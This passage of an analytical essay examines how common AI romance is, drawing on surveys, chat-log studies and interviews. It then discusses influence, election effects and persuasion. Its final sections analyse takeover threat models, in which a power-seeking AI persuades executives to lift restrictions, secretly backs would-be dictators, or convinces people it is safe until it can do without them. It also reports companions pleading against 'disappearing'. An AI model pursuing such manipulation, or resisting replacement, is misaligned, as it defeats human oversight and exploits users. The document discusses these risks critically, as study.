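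According to Willoughby and colleagues' summary of the Wheatley Institute's 2025 report, one in five American adults had used a romantic AI companion, about eight times the share in the Elon poll. Among people in their twenties, it was one in four. The 2025 and 2026 figures can't be used to tell whether AI romance is spreading or declining, because the 2026 survey excluded single people.

### Teenagers, and the 28% figure

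Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, reported in 2025 that 8% of teenagers had used AI companions for flirtation or romance. This is similar to the figures for young adults. Many of these teenagers may have been experimenting, for example by flirting with a chatbot in front of friends, rather than looking for a partner.

The 28% figure comes from a survey that a Texas counselling firm ran in the same year, which asked American adults about intimate or romantic relationships with AI. Pew's survey suggests that this figure is far too high. Only about half of American adults used chatbots even in early 2026, so if 28% of adults had had such a relationship, that would be more than half of all users.

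These surveys differ in almost every respect that matters:

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainie and Husser | US internet users aged 18 and over | Romantic chat | Six months | 2.4% |
| Common Sense Media | US teenagers | Flirtation or romance | Any | 8% |
| Gallup | Americans aged 18–28 | A chatbot as girlfriend or boyfriend | One month | 10% |
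| Willoughby and colleagues | Partnered Americans aged 18–30 | Chatting "often" with a romantic companion | Unspecified | 15% |
| Wheatley Institute, 2025 | US adults | Using a romantic companion | Any | About 20% |
| Counselling firm | US adults | An intimate or romantic relationship | Any | 28% |

### Asking students about someone they know

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, found that 19% of students said they or a friend had talked to an AI to have a romantic relationship. This figure often appears alongside the others, but it measures something different because it includes friends. According to Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025), about 1,000 students aged roughly 14 to 18 took part in the survey.

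Some readers overlooked that the question also covered friends. For example, mitú's *One in Five Teens Admit to Dating An AI Chatbot* reported that 19% of the students admitted to having such a relationship themselves. When a question includes other people, many respondents can answer yes even if the behaviour is rare.

Suppose that 2% of students have had a romance with an AI and that each student knows about the love lives of ten others. A student will say no only if all 11 people, including the student, have never had one. The chance of that is 0.98 multiplied by itself 11 times, so the share who say yes is

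1 − 0.98¹¹ = 0.20

or 20%, almost exactly what the survey found. The same 19% could come from very different true rates:

| Other students whose love lives each student knows about | True rate that would produce 19% |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| 5 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 1.0% |

This assumes that AI romances are spread randomly among students. If they cluster in certain groups of friends, fewer students will know of one, so the true rate must be higher. Secrecy has the same effect, since students can't report a romance that a friend has kept secret. Gossip has the opposite effect. If everyone at a school of 1,000 heard about one boy with an AI girlfriend, they could all answer yes.

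The survey is therefore consistent with a true rate of 2%, but it doesn't establish one. Its other results have the same problem. The Up and Up's *Nearly half of high schoolers have had a relationship with AI* reports that 43% of the students said they or someone they knew had asked AI for relationship advice. Comparing this figure with the one for romance is more informative than either figure alone. More than twice as many students knew of someone asking AI for relationship advice as knew of someone having a romance with it, even though advice is probably less exciting to gossip about.

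### False answers

Some people who take online surveys don't read the questions. Most cheap surveys are "opt-in", meaning that people sign up and earn a small reward for each survey, so the quickest way to make money is to click through as many as possible. Pollsters call people who click through without reading "bogus respondents".

They do little damage to questions about common behaviour but can ruin questions about rare behaviour. In 2020, the Pew Research Center found that between 4% and 7% of respondents from widely used opt-in sources were bogus, and that they tended to pick positive answers. Suppose that 2% of people really use AI for romance, that 6% of respondents are careless, and that careless respondents say yes half the time. The survey will show

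0.94 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.049

or 4.9%, more than double the true rate. If nobody in the country had ever flirted with a chatbot, it would still show 3%. But if the true rate were 40%, the survey would show 40.6%, and nobody would notice the error.

Real surveys have produced much worse results than this. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents who gave their age as under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share rounds to zero. In another opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its random sample the same question.

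Both of those absurd results were for people under 30, the group in which researchers most often look for AI romance. Bogus respondents often claim to be young, possibly to qualify for the many surveys of young people.

Online opt-in polls still attract bogus respondents. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 opt-in respondents four questions whose honest answer was almost certainly no. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. In all, 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions. If 18% of respondents were careless and said yes to AI romance half the time, a true rate of 2% would appear as nearly 11%.

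Mercer's questions also flagged men more often than women, by nine percentage points. Men's apparent tendency to have AI girlfriends may therefore come partly from careless respondents, some of whom may not be men.

How much bogus respondents affect a survey depends on how the researchers found and checked participants. Willoughby and colleagues used panels from Qualtrics, a survey company. They removed people who failed attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree", and looked for people who gave the same answer to every question. These precautions were sensible, but Mercer reports that checking for repeated answers misses most bogus respondents, and so do many attention checks.

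The sample's make-up is also unusual. About 15% described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, well above the share in most surveys of young Americans, and 19% gave their race or ethnicity as "other". Careless answers or an unrepresentative panel could explain this.

If 12% of the respondents had falsely answered "often", just as 12% of young people claimed to command nuclear submarines, only about 3% of the rest would really be regular users. This is only an illustration, because the question had four possible answers rather than two, and the researchers had removed some of the careless respondents. But it shows that the true rate could be several times lower than the 15% found in an opt-in panel.

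The Elon poll is also an online survey of people who signed up to a panel. Only people who ticked at least one personal use of AI could continue, so bogus respondents would have been concentrated among the 1,000 who did. If 6% of the original 4,031 were careless and all of them got through, they would make up nearly a quarter of those 1,000 companion users.

Two details suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale. If half of those careless people had ticked romantic chat, they alone would have made up 3% of the sample, more than the 2.4% the poll found. The poll's list of chatbots also included Doubao, a Chinese product that hardly anyone uses in the United States, so ticking it would be a sign of careless answering. The share of companion users who ticked it rounds to zero, though some careless respondents may tick only names they recognise.

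Elon's 2.4% therefore looks more trustworthy than the larger figures from other opt-in panels. But it is based on about 90 people who reported romantic chat, so a few dozen false answers would change it a lot.

### Who paid for the surveys

Many of the organisations behind these figures have something to gain from large ones. The Wheatley Institute says its mission includes strengthening the family, and *Secret Soulmates* calls AI companionship "counterfeit" love. The summary of findings in the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* appears on the same page as a request for donations to support marriage and family life. A counselling firm might win clients if people believe that more than a quarter of adults have had a romance with AI. VML advises companies on consumer trends, so it benefits when a trend looks new and large. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Common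 Sense Media both want more protection for young people.

Sponsors have more influence over which questions a survey asks and which answers reach the headline than over the answers themselves, and none of this shows that anyone made up results. The Institute for Family Studies acknowledges that exact rates are hard to establish, but argues that "even the most conservative of recent estimates" show a trend that deserves attention, and gives Gallup's 10% as the comparison. The later Elon poll implies a much lower rate.

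Elon's researchers also have some stake in the subject. They describe companion users as possible "harbingers" of how more people will live, and a definition that includes entertainment makes that group look much bigger. But their figure for romance is the lowest of all, so it is hard to argue they inflated it.

### People who are too embarrassed to answer

Some people surely hide an AI romance from pollsters, and may well do so because they expect others to pity them. In a Pew survey from June 2026, 39% of American adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for loneliness, and 19% thought they did more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026).

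In a survey by Willoughby and colleagues, 30% of regular users in couples said their human partner knew nothing about the AI companion. These people still told the researchers about it, so someone who hides it from a partner won't necessarily hide it in an anonymous online survey.

If a third of the people who had used AI for romantic chat denied it, the true figure would be 3.6%, not the 2.4% in Elon's survey. If half denied it, the true figure would be 4.9%. Nobody has measured how many people deny it, but online forms probably reduce the problem because respondents don't have to admit anything to an interviewer.

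The errors from shame and carelessness don't cancel out when the behaviour is rare. Only the few people who have had an AI romance can hide it out of shame, but anyone in the sample can say yes by mistake. In the example with a true rate of 2% and 6% careless respondents, suppose that a third of the careful respondents who had had an AI romance were too embarrassed to say yes. The survey would show 4.3% instead of 4.9%, still more than twice the true rate.

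### A range for each age group

The evidence is too weak to support a single figure, but it is good enough to rule out the highest ones. The ranges below estimate how many Americans have used AI for romance at least once in the past six months, including people who only flirted with it. They are based mainly on the Elon poll, with Pew's figures for companionship as a rough upper limit.

| Age | Estimated share | Main evidence |
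|---|---|---|
| 13–17 | 2–8% | Common Sense Media's 8%; the students' 19%, which fits a true rate of about 2% |
| 18–29 | 3–8% | Elon, a little under 4%; Pew, 7% for companionship; Gallup, 10% |
| 30–49 | 2–5% | Elon, a little under 4%; Pew, 6% for companionship |
| 50 and over | Up to about 1% | Elon, about 1%; Pew, 1–2% for companionship |

The upper end of the range for people under 30 is below Gallup's 10% because some respondents probably answered carelessly. If 6% of them did, and half of those said yes, the true rate would be 7.4%. If Gallup's respondents were more careful than that, the range should extend to 10%. The range for teenagers is especially uncertain because its lower end depends on a guess about how many people's love lives a student knows about.

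These ranges work out to between 1% and 4% of all American adults, or about 3 million to 11 million people. Most other countries lack comparable surveys, and Gallup's study of young people found large differences between countries, so American rates can't safely be applied elsewhere. Records of real chats provide a separate check, though the counts are usually of conversations, not people.

The number of people with a continuing AI partner must be lower, because these ranges include people who flirted with a chatbot once out of curiosity. Gallup's question about an AI girlfriend or boyfriend comes closest to measuring that number, but it doesn't separate brief use from a continuing relationship. A man who tried one for an evening in October 2025 would have given the same answer as Vera, if she had been young enough to take part.

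## What chat records and users' accounts show about AI romance

Companies that run chatbots can see whether people flirt with AI from their records of conversations, which, unlike surveys, aren't distorted by people ticking boxes at random. But the resulting figures are for conversations or messages instead of people, and the software that sorts them makes mistakes.

### Anthropic's records of Claude

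The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which covers about 4.5 million conversations from adults' free and Pro accounts. The conversations took place over 13 days in April 2025, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). The company had a small Claude model sort them to protect privacy.

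The model removed conversations whose main purpose was to produce something, such as a cover letter or a short story. It then gave each remaining conversation every label that applied. The labels included coaching, counselling, advice about other people, companionship, romantic roleplay and sexual roleplay. Roleplay counted only if the user had sent at least four messages.

About 131,000 conversations, or 2.9% of the total, got at least one of these labels. Most were advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1%.

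The 0.1% figure probably leaves out people like Vera, the woman in love with her customised version of Claude. Anthropic defined romantic roleplay as acting out a romance, for example by pretending to date. Vera isn't pretending, so the model might well have classed her conversations with Theodore as companionship, which included any search for "mutual (possibly platonic) emotional connection". So it is safer to say that romance made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude.

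The sorting was also imperfect. Human raters labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and the model's category matched theirs 84% of the time. When a category is rare, false cases can outnumber real ones even at a low error rate, as they do in surveys. If the model mistook just one ordinary conversation in 1,000 for a romance, those errors alone would produce a figure of 0.1%. Anthropic notes that some conversations labelled as romantic roleplay or companionship may have been requests for advice about human relationships. The count could also have missed some romances. If a man had Claude write a love story about himself and Claude, for example, that conversation might have been removed at the first step.

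Romance is also likely to be uncommon in conversations with Claude, because Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay and prohibits sexually explicit content. Even so, some long conversations that began as coaching or counselling turned into companionship.

Advice about love is more common. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* describes a separate Anthropic analysis of one million conversations, in which about 6% of conversations sought personal advice and 12% of those concerned relationships. That makes

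0.06 × 0.12 = 0.007

or about 0.7% of all conversations. The two analyses used different samples and categories, so they are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that Claude hears much more often from people like the man with the curry, wondering whether to text a woman from his climbing class, than from people who want to roleplay a romance.

### OpenAI's records of ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model assigned one message from each conversation to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. "Relationships and Personal Reflection" accounted for 1.9% of messages and "Games and Role Play" for 0.4%.

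None of the 24 categories was romance. A declaration of love to ChatGPT could have fallen under either of those two, or under greetings and chitchat, or even fiction. The 1.9% also includes people thinking through their marriages. The study therefore can't give a figure for romance, but it suggests that romance is a small part of ChatGPT use.

Chatterji and colleagues left out users who gave their age as under 18, people who weren't logged in, banned accounts, deleted conversations, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. People who are embarrassed about an AI girlfriend have good reason to delete those conversations or refuse permission, so these exclusions probably removed a larger share of romantic conversations than of others. Sampling one message per conversation may also have hidden some romantic use, because a romantic conversation lasting several weeks had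 the same chance of selection as a single short question.

In June 2025, people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day, so even the small share involving games and roleplay came to about 10 million a day.

These results contradict a popular ranking from 2025, which put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. Its author collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and Chatterji and colleagues think this made the ranking unrepresentative. Their explanation seems right, because people who fall in love with a chatbot are much more likely to write about it online than people who use one to shorten an email.

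Personal use has grown since then. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the shift away from work continued until at least December 2025. OpenAI's latest release, *Signals individual data*, extends to September 2026 but tracks broad topics, not romance. Personal use also includes everyday questions, such as how to cook something, so its growth doesn't necessarily mean that romantic use has grown.

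### Why the records and the surveys can both be right

The best poll suggests that 2% to 3% of American internet users have had romantic chats with AI, while romance seems to make up well under 1% of conversations with Claude. These figures don't conflict, because most people who flirt with a chatbot also use it for other things. If 3% of users have romantic chats, and these are a tenth of their conversations, the romantic share of all conversations is

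0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003

or 0.3%. The result depends heavily on how often the romantic users are romantic:

| Users who have romantic chats | Romantic share of their conversations | Romantic share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 28% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 28% | 1% | 0.28% |

This assumes that romantic users have as many conversations as everyone else. If they had twice as many, the 0.3% would become nearly 0.6%.

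The highest survey figure in the table, 28%, comes from a counselling firm. AI companies' chat records can't rule it out, because all those people might have flirted once and never again. But the records make it unlikely that so many people have regular romances with ChatGPT. If a tenth of those users' conversations were romantic, romance would make up 2.8% of the total, more than everything OpenAI counted as relationships, personal reflection, games and roleplay combined.

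People who want romance may also choose other products. In Willoughby and colleagues' survey of young Americans with partners, ChatGPT was the most common platform among users of AI companions, who also mentioned Gemini, Grok and specialised apps. Claude's records would include almost none of this use. ChatGPT also limits mature content. According to *Large Language Lovers*, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would allow such content for adults who had verified their age, but abandoned the plan in March 2026.

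### How many people use companion apps

The best available figure for companion apps, the *International AI Safety Report*'s "tens of millions of users", is too vague to show how many people use them for romance. Many people use these apps for friendship or to talk to a cartoon character, and some use several. One young man in the study *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) used Replika, Nomi and Kindroid, so adding up the three apps' user numbers would count him three times.

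People often repeat that about 40% of Replika's users call it a partner, but this means very little unless we know which users the figure covers. Suppose that 10 million people have downloaded an app, a million open it in a typical month and 100,000 pay for it. Then 40% of paying customers is 40,000 people, while 40% of everyone who downloaded it is 4 million. People who keep using the app and pay for it are also likely to be the most attached, so a figure for them can't be applied to those who tried it for an evening.

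### How the relationships begin

Interviews give a better idea of what these relationships are like. *Large Language Lovers* focused on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members. Most of their companions run on ChatGPT. The researchers used software to analyse 41,867 posts and comments, and interviewed 13 people from this and similar communities, 11 of them women. Their survey drew 502 responses, but they kept only 43 after removing spam and answers they didn't trust.

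None of the 13 interviewees had been looking for romance. Some had started by asking for help with job applications or advice about work, and others by writing stories or role-playing. Several said the chatbot was the first to use romantic language, for instance by suddenly calling them "wife" or "husband". A language model continues the text it has, so weeks of affectionate messages would make this more likely, and the interviewees may have been sending such messages for some time without noticing.

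The 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study, who had their AI romances between the ages of 18 and 25, more often knew what they were looking for. Ten used apps such as Replika and Character.AI. One turned to an AI companion because she had no family or friends near her university, and another needed a distraction after a breakup. Others had seen someone show off a chatbot on TikTok, or wanted to try a relationship with a celebrity or a goddess. One man wanted company while he revised for exams.

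People who use a general-purpose assistant may well start a romance with it by accident, while people who install a companion app often start one on purpose. Neither study can show how common each kind of beginning is, because both recruited mainly through online communities, where people who tried an AI romance and lost interest are unlikely to spend much time.

### What people get from an AI partner

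The young people most valued a partner who was always available and whom they couldn't burden. A woman with depression told Claude how she felt because she thought her friends preferred her cheerful. One man's girlfriend had told a friend his secrets, which then spread through his whole circle. He felt safer confiding in a company that had no interest in gossip about him.

In *Large Language Lovers*, six of the 13 interviewees said AI met emotional needs that the people around them did not. Six described past trauma, and eight volunteered that they had autism or ADHD.

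Chatbots can sometimes meet these needs without much insight. One autistic man talked to his AI boyfriends for about 20 minutes when he was overwhelmed. He said he didn't want advice, only someone to listen and say "I get you", which a chatbot can say to anyone.

Some users credited their companions with large changes in their lives. One interviewee in *Large Language Lovers* had left a religion. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a man stopped taking anxiety medication and gave up therapy after his companion helped him manage stress. A woman in the same study took her medication more reliably because her companion kept reminding her.

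These are much bigger decisions than signing a petition. But people also leave religions and stop taking medication without a chatbot's help, and no comparison group shows what these people would have done otherwise. The man may have wanted to stop anyway and found a companion that agreed with him.

Sometimes the user persuades the chatbot. One young woman told her DeepSeek companion that she loved it, and for several days it gently turned her down and told her to love someone in the real world. She told it that this was hurting her and kept asking, and eventually it said yes. This is better described as her persistence overcoming the chatbot's restrictions than as the chatbot manipulating her into a relationship.

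### When a company changes the model

An AI partner can change overnight when a company updates its software. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and replaced GPT-4o, which many people in these relationships had liked for its humour and spontaneity. Some said their companions had been "censored" or "lobotomized". About a third of the forum discussions analysed in *Large Language Lovers* were about changes to models or ways of coping with them.

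The forum's tone had been growing slowly more positive before the update and grew slowly more negative after it, with little change on the day itself. The update is a plausible cause, but the researchers' sampling may have exaggerated the change. They took the forum's highest-rated and newest posts, then added more from the same users. The older posts were therefore more likely to be popular ones, which may also have been happier. Not everyone disliked GPT-5, and one person was glad that her companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

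Few of the relationships ended because of the update. People rewrote their companions' instructions, saved long documents about their shared history, and moved the companions to other products, which they called "porting". To port Theodore, for example, Vera could give Gemini her notes on his personality and their life together, then see whether the result still seemed like him.

Users of other products had similar trouble. After a change to Claude's safety restrictions, one of the young women in Chen and Hiniker's study reminded Claude that it had promised to love her forever. Claude replied that it couldn't promise to stay the same, because the company could alter it at any time, and they argued about whether it had been dishonest. She felt betrayed by the reply, though it was more honest than the original promise.

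*Large Language Lovers* reports that some AI companions expressed fears of "disappearing" or asked their users to keep records of the relationship, which often strengthened the bond. Such pleas can exploit a user's guilt about abandoning a partner. But a model is also more likely to produce them when the user has been talking about their worries over the next update.

These episodes show that a company has great power over its users' relationships with their AI companions, but not that it can steer them as it wants. When OpenAI changed the way many companions talked, users complained, found workarounds or took their companions elsewhere.

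### How the relationships end

Thirteen of the 16 young people had conflicts with their AI companion. Seven broke up with it, and five of those went back.

Some relationships ended because the user no longer needed them. The man who wanted company during his exams lost interest once they were over. A woman who had started talking to a chatbot after a breakup deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. Another woman wanted someone to watch films with, but her companion could only discuss them.

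Others found it much harder to leave. One young woman stopped talking to her companion because she doubted that its love was real, but missed having someone to tell about nice food and funny things she had seen. She compared the relationship to taking drugs. Another participant had skipped classes to keep chatting. A man who was ashamed of his AI boyfriend gave it up, felt lonely and went back.

A companion chatbot can also upset people by letting them leave. One woman who was angry with her companion told it she was going to bed, and she got angrier when it just said goodnight. She wanted it to notice that she didn't really want to go, which would have taken a better understanding of her than it showed. In the experiment on farewells, researchers compared the manipulative replies with a plain goodbye like this one.

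### Human partners

Some people have both an AI partner and a human one. Five of the 13 interviewees in *Large Language Lovers* did, and only one of the five had hidden the AI relationship from their spouse. One man said his wife liked how happy the companion made him, while one woman's husband had once asked her to stop.

The young people described both good and bad effects on their human relationships. One woman learned from her chatbot to say when she was upset instead of letting her anger build up. Another had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend and called him "probably the biggest victim". A third found it harder to comfort other people because she had got used to an AI partner that comforted her and needed nothing in return.

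Secrecy was much more common in Willoughby and colleagues' larger survey. In that survey, 30% of regular users said their human partner knew nothing about the AI companion, and another 25% said their partner knew only part of it. Among frequent users who were hiding something, 69% said it was important that their partner didn't find out everything. 42% of frequent users said keeping the secret took little or no effort.

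Willoughby and colleagues see a contradiction between users' secrecy about AI romance and the fact that half of the regular users expected their partner to react well to the news. But the users who hide it may mostly be those who expect a bad reaction, since those who expect a good one have probably already told their partner.

To look for effects on the relationships themselves, the researchers compared the 9% of their sample who often both chatted and role-played with an AI companion with everyone else. They adjusted for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance. These are the estimated chances that a person's human relationship scored high on each measure:

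| Measure | Heaviest AI companion users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| Communication | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| Satisfaction | 56.9% | 49.3% |

The report says that heavy use lowered the likelihood of a stable relationship by 46%, but that figure is the drop in the odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The odds of high stability were 0.39 for the heaviest users (28.2 ÷ 71.8) and 0.74 for everyone else (42.4 ÷ 57.6). The chance of high stability was about a third lower for the heaviest users, at 28.2% compared with 42.4%.

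The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether AI companions made the relationships less stable. Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge this, although they write in one heading that AI companions "decrease" stability. People in shaky relationships may be more likely to look for an AI partner.

The difference in the survey could arise even if AI companions have no effect on human relationships, as long as they appeal less to people in stable ones. Suppose that, of 1,000 people with partners, 400 are in stable relationships and 600 are not. If 6% of the first group (24 people) and 11% of the second (66 people) take up an AI companion, then 27% of the 90 users are in stable relationships, compared with 41% of the 910 non-users (376 people). This is almost exactly the difference in the survey.

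Careless answers could produce some of the same pattern. Questions about stability often ask how frequently someone has thought about breaking up. If the report's questions did, a person who ticked the highest answer to everything would appear to be a heavy user of AI companions in a satisfying but unstable relationship. The report's numbers also need some caution because they are inconsistent. The share of regular users who found it easier to tell an AI companion about their feelings than to tell real people is 68% in the summary and 88% in the main text.

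The higher satisfaction among heavy users doesn't fit the view that AI companions simply ruin relationships. It came from satisfaction with physical intimacy, and heavy users also reported having sex with their human partners slightly more often. Willoughby and colleagues suggest that an AI companion may make people feel better for a while by letting them avoid difficult conversations, but their survey can't test that possibility either.

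A better study would question couples before either partner had an AI companion and then follow them for a year or two. If couples in which someone started using one became less stable than similar couples who had been equally happy at the start, that would be much stronger evidence of harm. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because someone might install the app just as they began to think about leaving.

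## When influence is large enough to matter

Suppose a careful study found that AI companions break up one couple in a hundred. The average couple would hardly notice any effect. But it would matter a great deal to the couple who separated, and if ten million couples used such apps, there would be 100,000 separations. Influence can cross three different thresholds:

- harm to one person, however little the AI affects everyone else
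- a small effect on many people, which nobody would notice in any one of them but which changes something they share, such as the result of an election
- influence over the few people who can restrain an AI, because they decide whether to release it, restrict it or switch it off.

### Harm to one person

An AI can seriously harm a few people without noticeably changing the average. The month-long trial of warmer and colder models found no average effect on emotional health, but it couldn't rule out such harm. If a chatbot with a billion users seriously harms one in a million, it harms a thousand people.

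Most of the evidence on such cases comes from lawsuits. A 2024 wrongful-death suit alleges that Character.AI's chatbots drew a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts before he killed himself, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, arguing that it made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users.

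These are allegations, and the number of states involved does little to support them. The complaints share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. A court also has to decide what would have happened to a particular person without the chatbot, and it has no control group.

### How a tiny effect could decide a vote

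Small effects can matter when they add up. Suppose ten million people vote in a referendum. Without any influence from AI, No would win by 50.1% to 49.9%, a lead of 20,000 votes. But three million of the voters use a chatbot that leans slightly towards Yes, and it moves 0.4% of them from No to Yes:

3,000,000 × 0.004 = 12,000

Each of these voters takes a vote away from No and gives one to Yes, so the gap changes by 24,000 and Yes wins by 4,000. More generally, the chatbot reverses the result if

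2 × *r* × *e* > *m*

where *r* is the share of voters it reaches, *e* is the net share of those voters who switch, and *m* is the winning margin as a share of all votes. Here the left side is 0.0024 and the margin is 0.002.

An effect of 0.4% means that one user in 250 switches sides. Nobody could detect that from their own conversations. Researchers who randomly gave some people the chatbot and compared how the two groups voted would need about 245,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if they knew how people had planned to vote. The eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion had only 3,160 participants.

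The calculation assumes that the chatbot discusses the referendum with all three million users, that the effect lasts until they vote, and that nobody pushes back. Changing any one of these assumptions changes the winner:

| Change to the example | Net voters moved to Yes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | Yes by 4,000 |
| The subject never comes up with 40% of users | 7,200 | No by 5,600 |
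| A rival chatbot with three million other users moves 0.1% of them to No | 9,000 | No by 2,000 |
| 60% of the effect fades before the vote | 4,800 | No by 10,400 |
| One user in 250 notices the bias and switches from Yes to No in annoyance | 0 | No by 20,000 |

So a very small effect can decide only a close vote, and fairly weak opposition can cancel it. But opposition isn't guaranteed. If several companies train their models on similar text and similar ratings, the models may all lean the same way without any company intending it, and a second popular chatbot would then extend the bias to more voters.

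### Influence over the people who can restrain an AI

An AI can influence the people who control it before it has many users, because developers are the first to talk to a new model and they decide whether it is safe to release. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies are the most obvious targets for a persuasive, power-seeking AI. They tend to expect AI to turn out well, or they would probably have chosen other jobs, and like most people they are biased in favour of things they helped create. An AI that won over such a person might get spyware into the code that the company's models write for everyone else, and would have access to almost a billion users.

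The essay's account of how particular executives would respond is guesswork. But the danger also depends on how a company makes decisions, which is easier to analyse. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of talking any one employee into lifting a restriction. If any of 20 employees can lift it alone, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

or 88%. If instead five people must all agree, the chance is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

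Both figures assume that each person decides independently, which isn't true if five executives all ask the same model for advice, or if four of them trust the judgement of the fifth. Requiring several people to agree therefore protects a company less than the calculation suggests, but it is still much safer than letting any one of them decide alone.

### Whether persuasion has a low ceiling

How worrying this is depends partly on how persuasive an AI could become. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* came out of an argument its author had with a friend, who thought there was "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, nobody can reliably profit from a well-known opportunity, because other traders have already taken it. On the friend's view, power works in much the same way, because when someone finds a new way to gain influence, rivals copy or block it and the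 public becomes suspicious. People start to adapt as soon as something seems odd, whereas a flaw in a computer program stays open until somebody fixes it.

Other sceptics point out that extra skill doesn't help equally in every activity. Nobody can be much better at noughts and crosses than a bright ten-year-old. Chess rewards far more skill, and its clear rules and definite results let players learn from every game. In politics, it is hard to tell whether a speech or the economy won an election, so even a very intelligent system might learn slowly. Few politicians have risen to the top in several political systems, which suggests that many successful ones happened to suit their time and place.

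One of the essay's readers adds that evolution may already have brought human brains fairly close to the limit in persuasion, because persuading others, unlike proving theorems, has probably helped humans to have children for a very long time. The reader has doubts about this, because language models already argue well.

The essay replies that a slight advantage is enough if an AI uses it patiently and works through people. It could help several ambitious humans gain power, dropping those who fail and putting more effort into those who make progress. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could wait too. The essay also notes that dictators have been unusually open about wanting power. Hitler and Lenin wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, which suggests that luck wasn't the only reason they succeeded. The essay concedes that Bonaparte was more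 of an opportunist.

History supports the essay up to a point, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 100 million have a dictator's ambition, and that over the years ten people become dictators, five of them from this group. An ambitious person's chance of success is then 0.5%, about 100,000 times anyone else's. Ambition clearly matters, but 995 of the 1,000 still fail, and history books mostly leave them out.

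Now suppose an AI secretly backs 100 of these people, without improving any one person's chances. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.39

or 39%, which is a good argument for backing many people at once. But if each of them has a 5% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. A patient AI with many human allies would need to be very good at keeping them quiet, or have allies who didn't know they were part of a plan.

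An AI could become powerful while still needing people to run the power stations. Another reader of the essay suggests that it would then convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up robot production, and take over once it could manage without human workers. That plan would work only if a great many people stayed convinced for years.

The experimental evidence is mixed. AI models have already been more persuasive than world-champion debaters in written conversation, so persuasion can exceed what the best humans achieve. But most of the effect faded within months. People also seem to adapt, since Claude became less persuasive with repetition in the quiz experiment.

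This supports the sceptics about persuading the public in a short time, but it is much weaker evidence about private influence over months or years, which nobody has tested properly. Opponents can hear and answer a politician who misleads voters on television, but nobody is there to contradict what a companion app tells a lonely man, or what a model tells an executive who uses it as an adviser. Even a low limit on persuasion isn't completely reassuring, since the chatbot in the referendum had to change the mind of only one user in 250.

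### From attachment to manipulation

Another of the essay's readers imagines a slightly superhuman AI persuader that is likeable rather than brilliant. Several talented people become attached to it and do difficult tasks for it, such as improving its abilities or discrediting its critics, perhaps without being asked. The reader admits that the people they have seen fall in love with chatbots were mostly older, and about four-fifths were women, while the young professionals who would be most useful to such an AI seemed fairly resistant. This is only one person's impression, but the scenario shows why people bring romance into arguments about power. The argument from romance to power has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

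**It is well established that people become attached to AI systems.** Warmer models made people more attached in the month-long trial, and surveys and interviews show that some people also form attachments without a researcher's encouragement.

**Attachment may lead people to trust chatbots and confide in them.** The Illinois Attorney General notes that Character.AI has collected private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. But people also confide in assistants they feel nothing for, so this doesn't show that attachment is the cause. The trial found that warmer models made people only slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts. People also became more willing to ask a sycophantic AI for personal advice after using it for a few weeks, which is some evidence of trust.

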